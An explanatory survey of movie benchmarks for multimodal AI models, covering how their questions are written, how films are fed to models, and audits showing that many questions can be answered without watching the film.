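# Movie benchmarks for multimodal AI models: do they test plot, emotion or surface description?

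## What is a movie benchmark, and what would count as understanding the story?

A movie benchmark is a test of how well an AI model understands films. It consists of a set of films or clips, a fixed list of questions about them, an answer key and a scoring rule, so researchers can compare many models on the same test. The models are multimodal, meaning language models that also take in images, video frames or sound. A clip is a piece of a longer film, lasting from a few seconds to several minutes.

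Some benchmarks use whole films, because a clip may leave out the event that explains it. *Long Story Short* (2024) has 979 questions about 95 complete short films, which average 12.7 minutes. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues, 2025) introduces MF² (Movie Facts and Fibs), a benchmark of 868 pairs of true and false claims about 53 full-length films.

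Understanding a story takes more than surface description, which means saying what is visible or audible at a moment. A model can do that well and still miss the moment's cause, purpose or place in the story. *Looking Beyond the Obvious* (Mago, Mettes and Rudinac, 2025) gives the example of a system that recognises a crowd gathering but cannot tell a protest from a celebration or an emergency. The answer to a plot question depends on the causes, goals or consequences that link events. But a model can also score well by reading the dialogue, guessing from the wording of the question or remembering a famous film, and the argument over movie benchmarks is largely about how much of a score comes from each.

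### Why researchers use films

Many long-video benchmarks use vlogs, instructional videos or footage from body-worn cameras, where nobody has arranged the events into a story. Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, chose commercial Hollywood films because film-makers construct a story and want the audience to follow it. The studios of roughly 1917 to 1960 favoured characters with goals, actions that follow from character, and endings that resolve the story. If a model can't follow a film like that, the failure is hard to blame on obscure material.

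Films also place causes far from their effects. A promise in the tenth minute can explain a killing in the eightieth, so a question about the killing can require a model to connect the two scenes. Verifying about half of the true claims in MF² requires more than one scene.

*MovieQA* (Tapaswi, Zhu and colleagues, 2015) observed that a film's images show who did what to whom but often not why, and that the dialogue tends to supply the reason. The images also contain many details that nobody meant as part of the story. *What, When, and How* (2026), a paper on narration for blind audiences, gives the colour of a passing car, the weather and an extra's clothes as examples. Unlike a novel's narrator, who chooses which details to mention, a camera records whatever is in front of it. Following a film therefore includes picking out the few visible things that matter, which a model has not done if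 it lists everything in the frame.

Copyright makes it hard to build benchmarks from films. Studios restrict copying, and benchmarks that link to YouTube lose their videos over time. Bamman and colleagues therefore used 61 popular films that are probably in the public domain in the United States, none later than 1963. The MF² films date from 1929 to 1963. Good results on films this old may not carry over to recent films, which have looser plots and faster cutting.

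### How a film reaches a model

Tapaswi and colleagues estimate that a two-hour film has more than 198,000 frames and almost 2,000 shots. Most models cannot take in that many images, so researchers use frame sampling, which means giving the model a fixed number of stills, usually taken at equal intervals. In a 90-minute film, 256 stills would be about 21 seconds apart, and 64 stills about 84 seconds apart. If a two-hour film has 2,000 shots, 256 stills can cover at most about one in eight of them.

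The number of frames each model receives varies widely, even within one benchmark. Zaranis and colleagues gave 10 frames per film to Ovis2 (an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run), 50 to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 120 to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1,024 to Qwen2.5-VL. Their films average 88 minutes, so the gap between frames ranges from almost nine minutes for Ovis2 to about five seconds for Qwen2.5-VL. But more frames do not necessarily improve accuracy. When Bamman and colleagues raised the number from 64 to 256 for six models, accuracy rose by at most 3.6 percentage points.

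Stills carry no sound, so many tests add subtitles, which give the model the dialogue as text. Subtitles often omit the speaker's name, so a line such as "I did it" leaves open who did it unless the model can match the line to a face. Another method uses one model to write captions for each stretch of film and a second model to answer from the captions. Some models accept video directly. Bamman and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash each film in full with its audio track, which adds tone of voice, music and off-screen sounds.

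A score thus reflects both the model and the input it was given, and comparisons with people should also account for differences in input. In the MF² study, the human participants watched the films with sound, whereas the models received stills and subtitles.

### Answer formats and chance accuracy

In a multiple-choice test, the model picks one of several options, and the wrong ones are called distractors. Chance accuracy is the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four options and 20% with five. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of four-option questions and guesses the rest at random. Its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 40% corresponds to knowing the answers to only 20% of the questions.

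Distractors are hard to write, and a weak one makes the right answer easier to guess. Partly for this reason, Zaranis and colleagues instead used pairs of claims, one true and one false, that differ as little as possible. One true claim has a bomb exploding in a bus, and its false counterpart changes the bus to an aquarium. The model judges whether each claim is true without seeing the other.

A model that guesses at random gets 50% of single claims right, and so does one that answers "false" to everything. Pairwise accuracy guards against this by giving credit only when the model judges both claims in a pair correctly. If a model answers "true" with probability *p* whatever the claim, it gets a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is 25% when *p* is 0.5 and zero when the model always gives the same answer. The open-weight model Aria, working from frames alone, scored 50.0% on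 single claims and 2.5% on pairs, which suggests that it gave the same answer to nearly every claim.

Free answers, in which the model writes a sentence or a paragraph, are hard to guess and have no fixed chance accuracy. They are also harder to grade, because a person or a model judge (a language model used as grader) has to compare each answer with a reference. *LF-VideoQA* (2026) uses reference answers of up to 140 words built from separate claims, and drops any claim that the screenplay does not support. A single claim can depend on much of the film. For example, if the story treats a character's belief as a delusion early on but shows it to be right near the end, the benchmark counts the belief as true.

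### One scene, four questions

Psychologists describe following a story as building an event model, a running mental picture of who is present, where and when things happen, what the characters want and what caused what. The event-indexing model, a theory of reading summarised in *Situation models, mental simulations, and abstract concepts in discourse comprehension*, similarly holds that readers link events by time, place, the people and things involved, cause and motive.

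Stories leave gaps in this chain, and the audience fills them. Smith, Hutson and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging a Gap in Coherence*, tested this with wordless picture stories. In one, a frog leaps into the air near a band, then lands in a saxophone, and then the player peers into the instrument. Some viewers didn't see the picture of the frog landing. People were more likely to offer explanations for what they saw when such a picture was missing, because they had to work out, for example, why the musician had stopped playing.

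Looking at the right part of the screen is not enough to understand the story. In *What Would Jaws Do?*, Loschky, Larson and colleagues (2015) showed people a 12-second clip from the James Bond film *Moonraker*, with or without the part of the film that leads up to it. According to the summary in *What is the role of the film viewer?*, the two groups differed greatly in what they understood but looked at nearly the same places.

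An invented example illustrates the problem for benchmarks. Forty minutes into a 90-minute film, Daniel tells his sister Marta that he has applied for a job at sea and will leave as soon as the company takes him. Half an hour later, a silent two-second shot shows a shipping company's name on an envelope. Marta then burns the letter at the stove for eight seconds. Daniel comes in and asks whether there was any post. She says "Nothing today" and smiles.

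A model can answer the question "What is Marta burning?" from one clear frame. A sample of 256 evenly spaced frames has about a 38% chance of including the eight-second action, and a sample of 64 has less than a 10% chance. But if the wrong options are a hat, a chair and a loaf of bread, a model can pick the correct answer, a letter, without seeing the film.

To answer *Why does she burn it?*, the model needs to connect Daniel's announcement with the name on the envelope and infer that Marta wants to keep him at home. The envelope is on screen so briefly that a sample of 256 frames would include it about one time in ten. But if Marta confesses in the last act that she burned the letter to make him stay, a model with subtitles can repeat her explanation without connecting the earlier events. If the film were famous, the model could also answer from a plot summary in its training data.

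A benchmark question might be "What does Marta feel when she answers Daniel?" Her face alone suggests she is happy, but a viewer who knows she is lying could reasonably answer "guilty" or "afraid". Changing the question to "What does Marta feel when she lies to her brother?" would give away most of the answer by revealing the lie.

*Had Daniel applied for the job before Marta burned the letter?* Answering this from the film requires finding two scenes and working out their order in the story, which a flashback could make different from their order on screen. It is quicker to guess the answer from common sense, because companies reply after people apply.

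A correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it, so researchers run controls. They remove the whole film, just the picture or just the dialogue, and measure how far the score falls.

MF² has a real case of this kind from the thriller *Suddenly* (1954). Criminals are holding a family in their house, and the grandfather fakes a heart attack to get a glass of water. A technician prepares an electrical trap while pretending to repair the television. The grandfather then spills the water, and one of the criminals steps in it and gets a fatal shock. The benchmark pairs the true claim that he spilled it on purpose with the false claim that it was an accident. The spill could look much the same either way, so a viewer has to infer the intention from the scenes around it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not get both claims right with any of the inputs that Zaranis and colleagues tried. With subtitles alone,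 it cited the line "Oh, butterfingers!" but could not establish who had spilled anything.

Not every story question has a single right answer. *NarraBench* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025) lists fifty narrative tasks and marks which ones do. It puts identifying a character's name in that group, but places motive and causality, which are central to most plot questions, among the tasks where readers can reasonably differ. The paper also surveys 78 existing benchmarks for language models and estimates that they cover only 27% of the list well.

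### Early datasets

The first large film datasets were built to test description. *Movie Description* (Rohrbach, Torabi et al., 2016) presented the Large Scale Movie Description Challenge (LSMDC), which matches 118,114 sentences to clips from 202 films. The clips average 4.8 seconds, and the task is to write a sentence for each. Most of the sentences come from audio description, the narration that lets blind people follow a film, and the rest come from scripts. A scene from *This Is 40* shows how the two sources differ. The audio description describes a woman smoking with a gloved hand, putting gum in her mouth and spraying herself with perfume. The script says she "sneaks" a cigarette, which explains the glove, the gum and the perfume.

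MovieQA shifted the focus from description to story. Tapaswi and colleagues collected 14,944 questions about 408 films, each with five answer options, and supplied video clips for 140 of the films. The question writers worked from plot summaries without watching the films, which led them to ask about events and motives, though later audits found that many of the questions could be answered without the film. Systems of the time did poorly. On the video questions, the best one scored 38.0% from subtitles and 23.1% from the picture, compared with 20% for guessing.

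Lei, Yu and colleagues (2018) designed the questions in *TVQA* to need both picture and dialogue. Paid workers watched subtitled clips of 60 to 90 seconds from six television series and wrote two-part questions, such as what a character was saying before he leaned over a bed. They produced 152,545 questions on 21,793 clips. People got 32.61% right when they saw only the question and its five options, 61.96% with the video, 73.03% with the subtitles and 89.41% with both. The two sources therefore complement each other, though the subtitles help more. However, most of the questions depend on less than 15 seconds of video, which is too short to show much of a plot.

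In *HLVU* (2020), Curtis, Awad and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology returned to whole stories, gathering ten openly licensed films that total about eleven hours. Under their plan, annotators watch each film at least twice and draw a knowledge graph, a network of points for characters, places and other entities, connected by lines for relations such as "parent of" or "employee of". Systems then fill in missing points in the graph, answer multiple-choice questions and trace every path from one character to another.

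For each missing point, a system submits a ranked list of candidates and scores one divided by the rank of the correct one. If the correct answers for three missing points are ranked second, first and fourth, the average score is (1/2 + 1 + 1/4)/3, or 7/12. This tests whether a system has kept track of a whole cast over a whole film, which can't be tested with a five-second clip. But this kind of graph is better for recording relationships, such as a marriage, than motives, such as why one spouse leaves.

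## What do the questions ask about, and who writes them?

MovieQA's question writers read plot summaries, while TVQA's watched short clips. Some newer benchmarks also use human writers, who watch whole films. Others use a language model to write questions from text about the film, such as audio description, a synopsis or the narration of a recap video, sometimes with question templates. The method affects the number of questions and what they ask about.

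### Questions from people who watched the film

Bamman and colleagues wrote the Classical Hollywood Narrative Benchmark, a set of questions about their public-domain films. Seven of them watched films from start to finish and wrote an average of 12.8 questions about each. They avoided wrong options that were obviously off-topic.

For MF², 26 researchers watched the films and wrote the pairs of true and false claims. Zaranis and colleagues told the writers to cover only events viewers would remember without rewatching, and to leave out details such as a detective's red T-shirt unless they matter to the story. People who had not written the claims for a film then watched it, judged the claims from memory and commented on any that were ambiguous or too detailed. Two reviewers read the comments and removed 104 of the 972 pairs.

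Someone who has watched the whole film can easily base a question on a line of dialogue that turns out to be false. In *Tight Spot* (1955), a policeman gives Miss Conley a dress and says it is from the government, but she later realises that he bought it himself. In MF², the true claim is that the dress was a personal gift from the policeman, and the false claim is that it was a gift from the government. A model that relies on the policeman's statement gets both wrong.

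Questions can still be ambiguous when their writers have watched the film. Members of the Hollywood team, with the films at hand, correctly answered only 82.0% of 133 questions they had not written, partly because some questions had more than one defensible option.

### How CinePile turns audio description into questions

*CinePile* (2024) has about 304,000 multiple-choice questions, nearly all written by language models, on 9,396 clips. The clips come from MovieClips, a YouTube channel that posts scenes from English-language films. Each clip contains a major plot point and typically lasts two to three minutes.

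The models that wrote CinePile's questions worked from written accounts of the clips, not the clips themselves. These accounts came from audio description, which people had already recorded for many films. A transcript of an audio-described film contains both the narrator's sentences and the dialogue. To find the part that belongs to a clip, a program compares the first three and last three lines of the clip's own transcript with the full text and extracts everything between the matches. Another program labels each sentence as description or dialogue, with 96% accuracy.

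The questions follow templates, which the team derived from about 30,000 questions that people had written for MovieQA, TVQA and the Perception Test, a benchmark of short videos. The team first replaced names with pronouns, so that "Why is Rachel hiding in the bedroom?" became "Why is she hiding in the bedroom?" After removing duplicates, it had 17,575 questions, which it grouped by similarity. With the names left in, the questions would have been grouped by name instead of theme. GPT-4 then read ten questions from each group and wrote four templates for it.

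This produced roughly 300 templates. The team dropped those that were too specific, such as one about what complicates a character's plans to propose marriage. It also merged similar templates and added some of its own, which left 86. One of these, "Physical Possession", asks what a named character is holding. The team sorted the templates by hand into five categories:

- character and relationship dynamics
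- narrative and plot analysis
- thematic exploration
- temporal questions
- setting and technical analysis

*CinePile*'s templates come from older questions, so its questions share some of their patterns, including those of MovieQA questions written by people who had not watched the films.

For each clip, Google's Gemini reads the text and picks the 20 most suitable question templates, and the program draws five or six of them at random. GPT-4 then uses the text, the drawn templates and an example question for each to write questions with right and wrong answers. Most of the early questions were about reasoning and understanding, so the team added templates for time and for visible details, and had Gemini write the questions about visible details. Each clip has about 32 questions.

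Some of these questions could be answered without seeing the film. The team's examples include a question about the colour of the pink house and another about what a bartender is using a shaker for, with the options of preparing a cocktail, doing groceries and collecting tips. The team gave three language models only the questions and options, and looked for questions that several of them got right. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, then explained how it had picked the answer, and the question-writing model used the explanation to rewrite the question or its options. These steps were repeated until Llama no longer answered correctly, up to a limit of five attempts.

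Rewriting repaired about 90% of the weak questions. Of those it couldn't repair, the team removed roughly 80 from the test set but left about 4,500 in the training set. These figures imply that some 50,000 questions, or about one in six, were originally weak. The repair shows only that Llama 3.1 70B can no longer guess the answers, and a stronger model may still be able to guess them from the wording.

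Finally, Gemini tried each question with the dialogue alone. The question got a vision-reliance score of 0 if Gemini answered correctly and 1 if it didn't. This measure is rough, because Gemini could guess correctly on a question that needs the picture, or misunderstand a line and fail a question that doesn't. Models taking the test get the video and the dialogue but never the audio description.

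### The Short Film Dataset

CinePile's clips are so short that even plot questions can rarely cover a cause in one scene and its effect in another. In *Short Film Dataset (SFD)*, Ghermi, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this and two other problems with earlier movie benchmarks. Researchers couldn't get many of the films because of copyright, and language models could answer questions about the famous ones from memory. Given only a film's title, the models answered up to 71.3% of MovieQA's questions correctly.

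The dataset uses 1,078 complete amateur films from Omeleto, a group of YouTube channels. The films average 13 minutes and are obscure enough that no model scored above 36.0% when given only the title.

Each film comes with a one-sentence pitch of about 15 words and a synopsis of about 97 words. GPT-4 wrote 7,104 questions from the title, pitch and synopsis, and added four wrong options to each. Some wrong options mix up characters or change the plot. Others are true statements from elsewhere in the synopsis that do not answer the question. People then removed almost a third of the questions because they were wrong, ambiguous, subjective, too simple or answerable from general knowledge, which left 4,885.

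A question was kept if the synopsis supported its answer, which is a weaker test than checking the answer against the film. One published sample is "How is Mr. Jones described?", with the answer "As stern and harsh." The synopsis presumably describes him that way, but perhaps nobody in the film describes him.

### What a model can ask from text

A model that writes questions from text has to find the right answers in that text too. Suppose a synopsis of the invented film about Marta and Daniel reads "Marta burns her brother's job offer to keep him at home." The obvious question is why she burns it, and the second half of the sentence is the answer. The synopsis doesn't mention her smile when she says there was no post, or the two seconds when the envelope is on screen, so the model would have no reason to ask about either.

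Such questions may still be hard for the tested model, which gets the film but not the synopsis and might have to work out Marta's motive from several scenes. But the text used to write the questions often overlaps with what the model is given. CinePile's question writers had the dialogue, which the tested models also get, so some questions only require finding the right line. Ghermi and colleagues found that language models given transcripts of the short films did about as well as people, while models given only the picture did much worse. One likely reason is that the facts in a short synopsis tend to be ones the characters also talk about.

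An advantage of working from audio description is that describers have already picked out the visible things that matter to the story, because they have to fit their sentences into pauses in the dialogue.

Recap videos are a more detailed source than synopses because they retell a film scene by scene in about eleven minutes. *MovieRecapsQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues) used GPT-4.1 to extract facts from the narration and write questions from them. The first versions revealed too much about the scene, so the model also wrote simpler ones without the identifying details. *CineMME* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) used models to draft questions about short clips and people to check that each clip supported the answer. This catches errors that a check against a synopsis would miss, but the models still choose the subjects of the questions.

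Zaranis and colleagues object that questions generated by language models may reflect the models' biases and be easier for models to answer. This concern applies to CinePile, because GPT-4 and Gemini generated its questions and Gemini also rated their difficulty.

### What human writing costs

People can write questions in bulk when the videos are short, as they did for TVQA. Writing them for whole films takes longer. Watching the 53 MF² films once takes 78 hours, and the work yielded 868 usable pairs, or about 16 per film. MovieRecapsQA used a model to write its questions and has about 137 per film.

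Checking the questions also takes time. Liu and colleagues estimate that people spent about 600 hours on CineMME's 1,916 questions, or about 19 minutes per question, even though models drafted them and the clips typically last two and a half minutes.

Smaller benchmarks give less precise scores. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model that gets half of the answers right, the margin is 1.4 percentage points on the 4,940 questions that Ghermi and colleagues count in CinePile's test set, and 3.9 points on the 628 questions in the final Classical Hollywood benchmark. Only 22 of those 628 questions concern symbolism, and for them the margin is 21 points, too wide to rank most models. The true margins are probably somewhat larger, because questions about the same film are not independent.

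A benchmark can have enough questions to compare total scores but too few to break them down by subject. CinePile has enough for a breakdown, but its precision doesn't make up for questions that test the wrong thing.

### Categories and their shares

The table compares the subjects of six benchmarks. "Yes" means that a benchmark has such a category, without a figure for its share.

| | CinePile | Short Film Dataset | MovieRecapsQA | CineMME | Classical Hollywood | MF² |
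|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Writer** | Models, from audio description and dialogue | Model, from synopses | Model, from recap narration | Models, with human checks | People who watched the film | People who watched the film |
| **Questions** | 303,828 | 4,885 | 8,231 | 1,916 | 628 | 868 pairs |
| Plot or story | Yes | Yes | 40.0% | 15.8% | 24.7% | Yes (events, causes) |
| Character or relationships | Yes | Yes | 38.3% | 23.6% | 21.5% | With events |
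| Theme or symbolism | Yes | Yes | 8.2% | – | 3.5% | – |
| Setting | Yes | Yes | 8.0% | – | 15.9% | – |
| Time and order | Yes | – | 5.5% | – | 8.4% | Yes |
| Emotion | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Visible facts or objects | – | – | – | 19.1% | 14.6% | – |
| Sound | – | – | – | 19.6% | – | – |
| Camera and composition | With setting | – | With setting | 21.9% | – | – |
| Viewpoint | – | – | – | – | 7.8% | – |
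| Portrayal of social groups | – | – | – | – | 3.5% | – |

Questions about plot and character make up 78% of MovieRecapsQA. In CineMME, about 61% of the questions fall under perception, audio or scene presentation. A model could score about 61% on CineMME while getting every question about the story and the characters' relationships wrong. Two models with the same overall score on these benchmarks may have quite different abilities.

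Filtering can also change the share of each question type. The Hollywood benchmark began with 779 questions, and Bamman and colleagues dropped 151 to reduce the number that models could answer from a film's title and year. This removed 39% of the questions about the portrayal of social groups but only 13% of those about setting.

The rows in the table match only roughly because each team categorized its questions differently. CinePile labels its templates, so every question from a given template gets the same label. Shaar and colleagues used CinePile's five categories but sorted finished questions with prompts. MF² allows several labels on one pair of claims, so its shares would add up to more than 100%.

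MF² is the only one of the six benchmarks with a category for emotion, but the others can include questions about it under other categories. For instance, one of CinePile's sample questions is about how the emotional state of Gru, the villain of *Despicable Me*, changes during a scene.

### What the labels hide

A category label gives the subject of a question but not how much of the film a model needs to answer it. A simple check is whether one frame or one line of dialogue would be enough.

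The Classical Hollywood benchmark classifies "Which character is shown smoking?" as a character question, a category it defines to include what characters do, say and wear. A model that can recognise the character's face needs only a single frame to answer it. The question doesn't test whether the model understands people's motives, though a reader who sees a high "character" score might well conclude that it does.

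One question in the plot category is "Why didn't Charles leave the crime scene right away after murdering Meinike?", and one of the options is that he is setting up a paper trail. That option describes an action, even though the question begins with "why". If it is the right answer, a model could choose it from the shots in which he lays the trail, without inferring what the trail is for.

The Short Film Dataset's sample questions are similarly mixed. One in the character category is about the nationality of a soldier who becomes a prisoner, which a uniform or a single line of dialogue could reveal. One in the story category is about what threatens Greg's home. The answer is that the house is in foreclosure and the bank is about to repossess it, which a viewer could probably learn from one remark about the bank.

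Two questions about another of the short films differ in how much a viewer has to infer. In the film, a man called Ernie puts on a chicken suit and lets strangers throw eggs at him. One question asks why people throw the eggs, and the answer is that he invites them to do it for money, which a viewer could learn from a sign or a sales pitch. The other asks for Ernie's main reason for doing this, which is grief over his wife's death. Unless somebody says so outright, a viewer has to connect his behaviour with what the film reveals about his marriage.

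The check also shows that some questions are harder than their labels suggest. The Hollywood benchmark puts "Which of these locations do we not see the interior of?" in its setting category, which sounds like surface description, but no single frame can show that the film never goes inside a building. A model has to keep track of the locations through the whole film, and it could miss a short interior scene if it sees only widely spaced stills.

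A model that sees only sampled frames may get the smoking question wrong because none of those frames shows the cigarette. Such questions can be hard to answer about a 90-minute film and still reveal little about whether the model follows the story.

Some benchmarks label the kind of evidence that a question needs. Shaar and colleagues mark 36% of their questions as depending mainly on dialogue, 22% on the picture and 43% on both. The MF² writers recorded whether each true claim needed one scene, several scenes or the film as a whole. They often found it hard to tell "several scenes" from "the film as a whole", and Zaranis and colleagues merged the two in their analysis.

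## Can the questions be answered without watching the film?

A question written from a synopsis can include enough of the story to reveal its own answer. Researchers check for this with a blind test, in which a model gets the question and the answer options but no film, sound or subtitles. If the model scores well above chance, part of its benchmark score doesn't depend on watching the film.

### The 2019 audit of MovieQA

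Jasani, Girdhar and Ramanan (2019), in *Are we asking the right questions in MovieQA?*, built a very simple model to answer the questions without watching the film. It learns from text to represent each word as a list of 300 numbers, called an embedding, with similar lists for words that often occur together. It averages the embeddings of the words in the question, does the same for each of the five options, and picks the option whose average is most similar to the question's.

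The model learned its embeddings from the Wikipedia plot summaries of the films in MovieQA. It got 49.9% of the validation questions right, compared with 20% for guessing. On the official test for questions with video clips and subtitles, it scored 47.0%, higher than every system that used the clips. Jasani and colleagues also gave their embeddings to an existing system that could use clips and subtitles. That system scored 50.0% with only the questions and answer options, and 48.9% with the clips and subtitles added.

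The cause is how people wrote the questions. Tapaswi and colleagues wanted each question to point to a particular place in the story, and their writers worked from plot summaries, so the questions are full of names and other specific words. Jasani and colleagues found that many correct answers also contain words from the relevant part of the summary, while the wrong answers don't. A model that has learned to associate "Harry" with "Quidditch" can match a question about one to an answer about the other without following the story.

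Accuracy depended heavily on the text used to train the embeddings. Embeddings trained on Google News gave 20.3%, and those trained on the plots of films outside MovieQA gave 18.2%, both close to guessing. For this simple model, the wording of the questions didn't help unless the embeddings had been trained on the plots of those particular films. A modern language model has probably read many of those plots in training, so its blind score can reflect both clever guessing and memory. Title-only tests, which also supply the film's title and year, give a better idea of how much comes from memory.

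TVQA, whose question writers had watched the clips, did better in the same audit, but still not well. A model given neither clips nor subtitles got about 40% of the questions right, where chance was again 20%, and the source of its embeddings made little difference. The comparison isn't quite even, because Jasani and colleagues had no plot summaries for the television series and trained embeddings on subtitles instead.

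### An audit of 115 video benchmarks

In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) carried out a much larger audit of 115 English multiple-choice benchmarks, most of them unrelated to film. They drew 300 questions from each, or used them all if there were fewer. For each benchmark, they compared a reference score with the scores of "attackers", which are models or simple programs that get less than the full test. The reference score comes from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was given 32 frames of each video, or 128 for some long videos on which it otherwise scored close to chance.

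The attackers work at five levels, and each level adds something to what the previous ones had.

| Level | What the attacker gets | Benchmarks that first break here |
|---|---|---|
| Option | The answer options without the question | 17 |
| Text | The question and the options | 13 |
| Pool | Other questions from the benchmarks, with their answers | 5 |
| Frame | One frame, or captions of 32 frames | 27 |
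| Order | 32 shuffled frames, or frames from a tenth of the video | 15 |
| Unbroken | – | 38 |

Testing a model on the answer options alone exposes carelessly written wrong answers. In a question about a basketball shot from ExAct, a benchmark about expert feedback on physical skills, four options call the person a "player" and the correct one says "participant". Shown only the options, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 answered 240 of the 300 ExAct questions correctly.

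Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both correctly answered a question in the benchmark MMR-V from the text alone. The question asks for a suitable title for a video. Ten of the options are general phrases about ratings, technology or office life, and the eleventh, which both models chose, names the television series *Black Mirror*.

At the pool level, an attacker can use other questions from the same benchmark and their answers. TimeScope, a benchmark of long videos, includes a question about what a girl does after getting a cup of coffee. The same question appears with a second video, with the same six options and the same answer. A program that copies the answer to the most similar earlier question gets the second one right. A model could have the same advantage if some of a benchmark's questions had leaked into its training data.

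Song and colleagues measure the damage with a quantity they call exploitability. If *c* is the chance accuracy of a benchmark, its exploitability at a given level is

ε = (accuracy of the best attacker up to that level) − *c*.

The benchmark breaks at the first level where some attacker comes within five percentage points of the reference score, *s*. The formal condition is ε ≥ *s* − *c* − 5, but chance accuracy, *c*, is also subtracted in ε, so it cancels out. Five points is roughly the margin of error for 300 questions.

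A benchmark can break under this rule either because the attackers score well or because the reference model scores badly. On VAU-Bench, which is about abnormal events, the blind score was 96.0%, while chance accuracy is 25%. On HourVideo, the reference model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored about 21%. Chance accuracy there is 20%, so random guessing is enough to break the benchmark. HourVideo may be a good test that was too hard for that model with so few frames.

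In total, 35 of the 115 benchmarks break before an attacker has seen any frames. The share is higher among newer benchmarks, at 30 of the 89 released in 2025 and 2026 (34%), compared with five of the 26 released up to 2024 (19%). The increase comes from the text and pool levels, where the newer benchmarks account for 17 of the 18 breaks.

Song and colleagues suggest this is because language models now write or polish many of the questions, which can make it possible to work out the answer from the text. They recounted with tolerances of three and eight points and with Claude Opus 5 as the reference, and the newer benchmarks came out worse each time. But with only 26 older benchmarks, the margin of error on the difference between 19% and 34% is about 18 points, so the trend could be due to chance.

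### ALLVB, where the frames add nothing

The suggestion about language models fits one of the largest film benchmarks, *ALLVB*. Tan, Luo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write its 252,420 questions about 1,376 films, which average nearly two hours. GPT-4o worked mainly from the scripts, dividing each into plots and sub-plots and then filling in 91 question templates, with five options per question. For one group of questions about small details, it used frames from the film instead.

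Tan and colleagues tried to prevent guessing. They told GPT-4o to keep the options similar in length, to base the wrong ones on the film, and to make sure nobody could deduce the answer from the question. A program then spread the correct answers over the five letters, so a model that always chose the same letter would score at most 22%. The other checks they describe cover format and accuracy. Volunteers compared the riskier questions with the films, but an accurate question can still be easy to guess.

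In the Video-Index audit, the blind score on ALLVB was 73.3%. Chance accuracy is 20%, so

ε = 73.3 − 20 = 53.3 points.

The reference score with 32 frames was 72.7%, so the breaking threshold is 72.7 − 20 − 5 = 47.7%. ALLVB therefore breaks at the text level or earlier, and its blind score is slightly higher than its score with frames.

Song and colleagues also compared the same model's answers with and without the frames, question by question. Of the 300 questions, the model got 190 right both times and 52 wrong both times. It got 30 right only without the frames and 28 right only with them. If the frames made no difference to accuracy, these 58 questions should split about evenly. McNemar's test, the standard check, gives (|30 − 28| − 1)² / (30 + 28) ≈ 0.017, or *p* = 0.90. This means that if the frames made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 90% of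 the time.

Showing the model more frames barely helped, even though 32 frames from a two-hour film are more than three and a half minutes apart. Claude Opus 5 scored 73% on ALLVB with 32 frames and 76% with 600, a difference within the margin of error. Subtitles might help more, but the audit didn't use the ones ALLVB supplies.

A likely reason for the high blind score is that Tan and colleagues told GPT-4o to begin questions about sub-plots by describing the scene, so that a model could find the right place in the film. That description also gives a blind model part of the story. Blind models may also answer from memory. Tan and colleagues rejected questions that mentioned the film's title, but a character's name and a description of a scene could be enough to identify a well-known film.

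MovieQA had the same difficulty. A question about a long film has to identify a particular moment, and adding detail to the description gives away more of the answer. The instructions for writing questions in *LF-VideoQA* are much stricter than ALLVB's, allowing at most 12 words to locate the moment, or 18 if one more detail is needed to distinguish it from similar scenes. The writer may name a place, an occasion or an object, such as "in the utility hallway", but may not report what anybody does, decides or learns there, so finding the moment is part of the test. If the same character appears in that place more than once, the writer adds a time, another person or an object.

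### Film benchmarks where the frames help

Two other film benchmarks in the audit, Video-Holmes and VELOCITI, give a different result. Video-Holmes asks about short suspense films, usually with six options, and VELOCITI asks about short film clips, with two. The table compares them with ALLVB, using scores from Song and colleagues. The last column shows the blind score's margin over chance as a fraction of the margin with frames.

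| Benchmark | Chance | Blind | With 32 frames | Gain from frames | Share of the above-chance score available blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLVB | 20.0% | 73.3% | 72.7% | −1 point | 101% |
| Video-Holmes | 16.7% | 54.3% | 67.7% | 13 points | 74% |
| VELOCITI | 50.0% | 65.3% | 93.7% | 28 points | 35% |

Video-Holmes and VELOCITI both pass the text-only test, because the model scores well over five points lower without frames than with them. On VELOCITI, adding frames corrected 98 wrong answers and made only 13 right answers wrong. The model scored 65.3% without frames, about 15 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

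The frames clearly help on Video-Holmes, but a model can get about three quarters of the above-chance score without them. If one model scores 60% and another 65%, the total doesn't show whether the second is better at using the frames or only better at guessing.

VELOCITI has its own weakness. Song and colleagues tried a program that applies a simple rule to the answers it has already seen for other questions about the same clip. By the end of the benchmark, it was getting about 89% right, 39 points above chance. This doesn't affect a model that hasn't seen the other answers, but it would matter a great deal if the questions and answers had been in the model's training data.

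### Four ways to guess the answer

*Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of shortcut that models use to answer questions without seeing the video or image. Its examples are questions that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered this way, taken from Video-R1-260K, a training set of general questions about videos and images.

Some questions hint at the answer in their wording. In "How does the cookie change after being decorated?", the word "decorated" already suggests the answer, that the cookie becomes more colourful. Other questions need only general knowledge. Most people would say, without watching the film, that a person descending a cliff probably relies on a rope for support.

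A model can answer by elimination when the wrong options are implausible. One question asks where a person is pouring cooking oil, and the options are the sink, the floor, the counter and the wok. A model can also guess what a typical video would show and happen to be right. Asked what a cat is doing, GPT-5-mini guessed that it was grooming itself, as cats often do.

These kinds overlap, since eliminating the sink and the floor also takes some knowledge of cooking. They apply to films too. In the invented film about Marta, the word "lies" was a clue of the first kind, and the hat, the chair and the loaf of bread were easy to eliminate.

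*CinePile* lists a rejected question about *The Croods*: "What happens right before Grug slips on a banana?" One of the options is that Grug angrily throws a banana down, and every model that tried the question without the clip got it right. Models may have answered some of the other rejected questions by remembering the script, which is more of a concern for films than for home videos.

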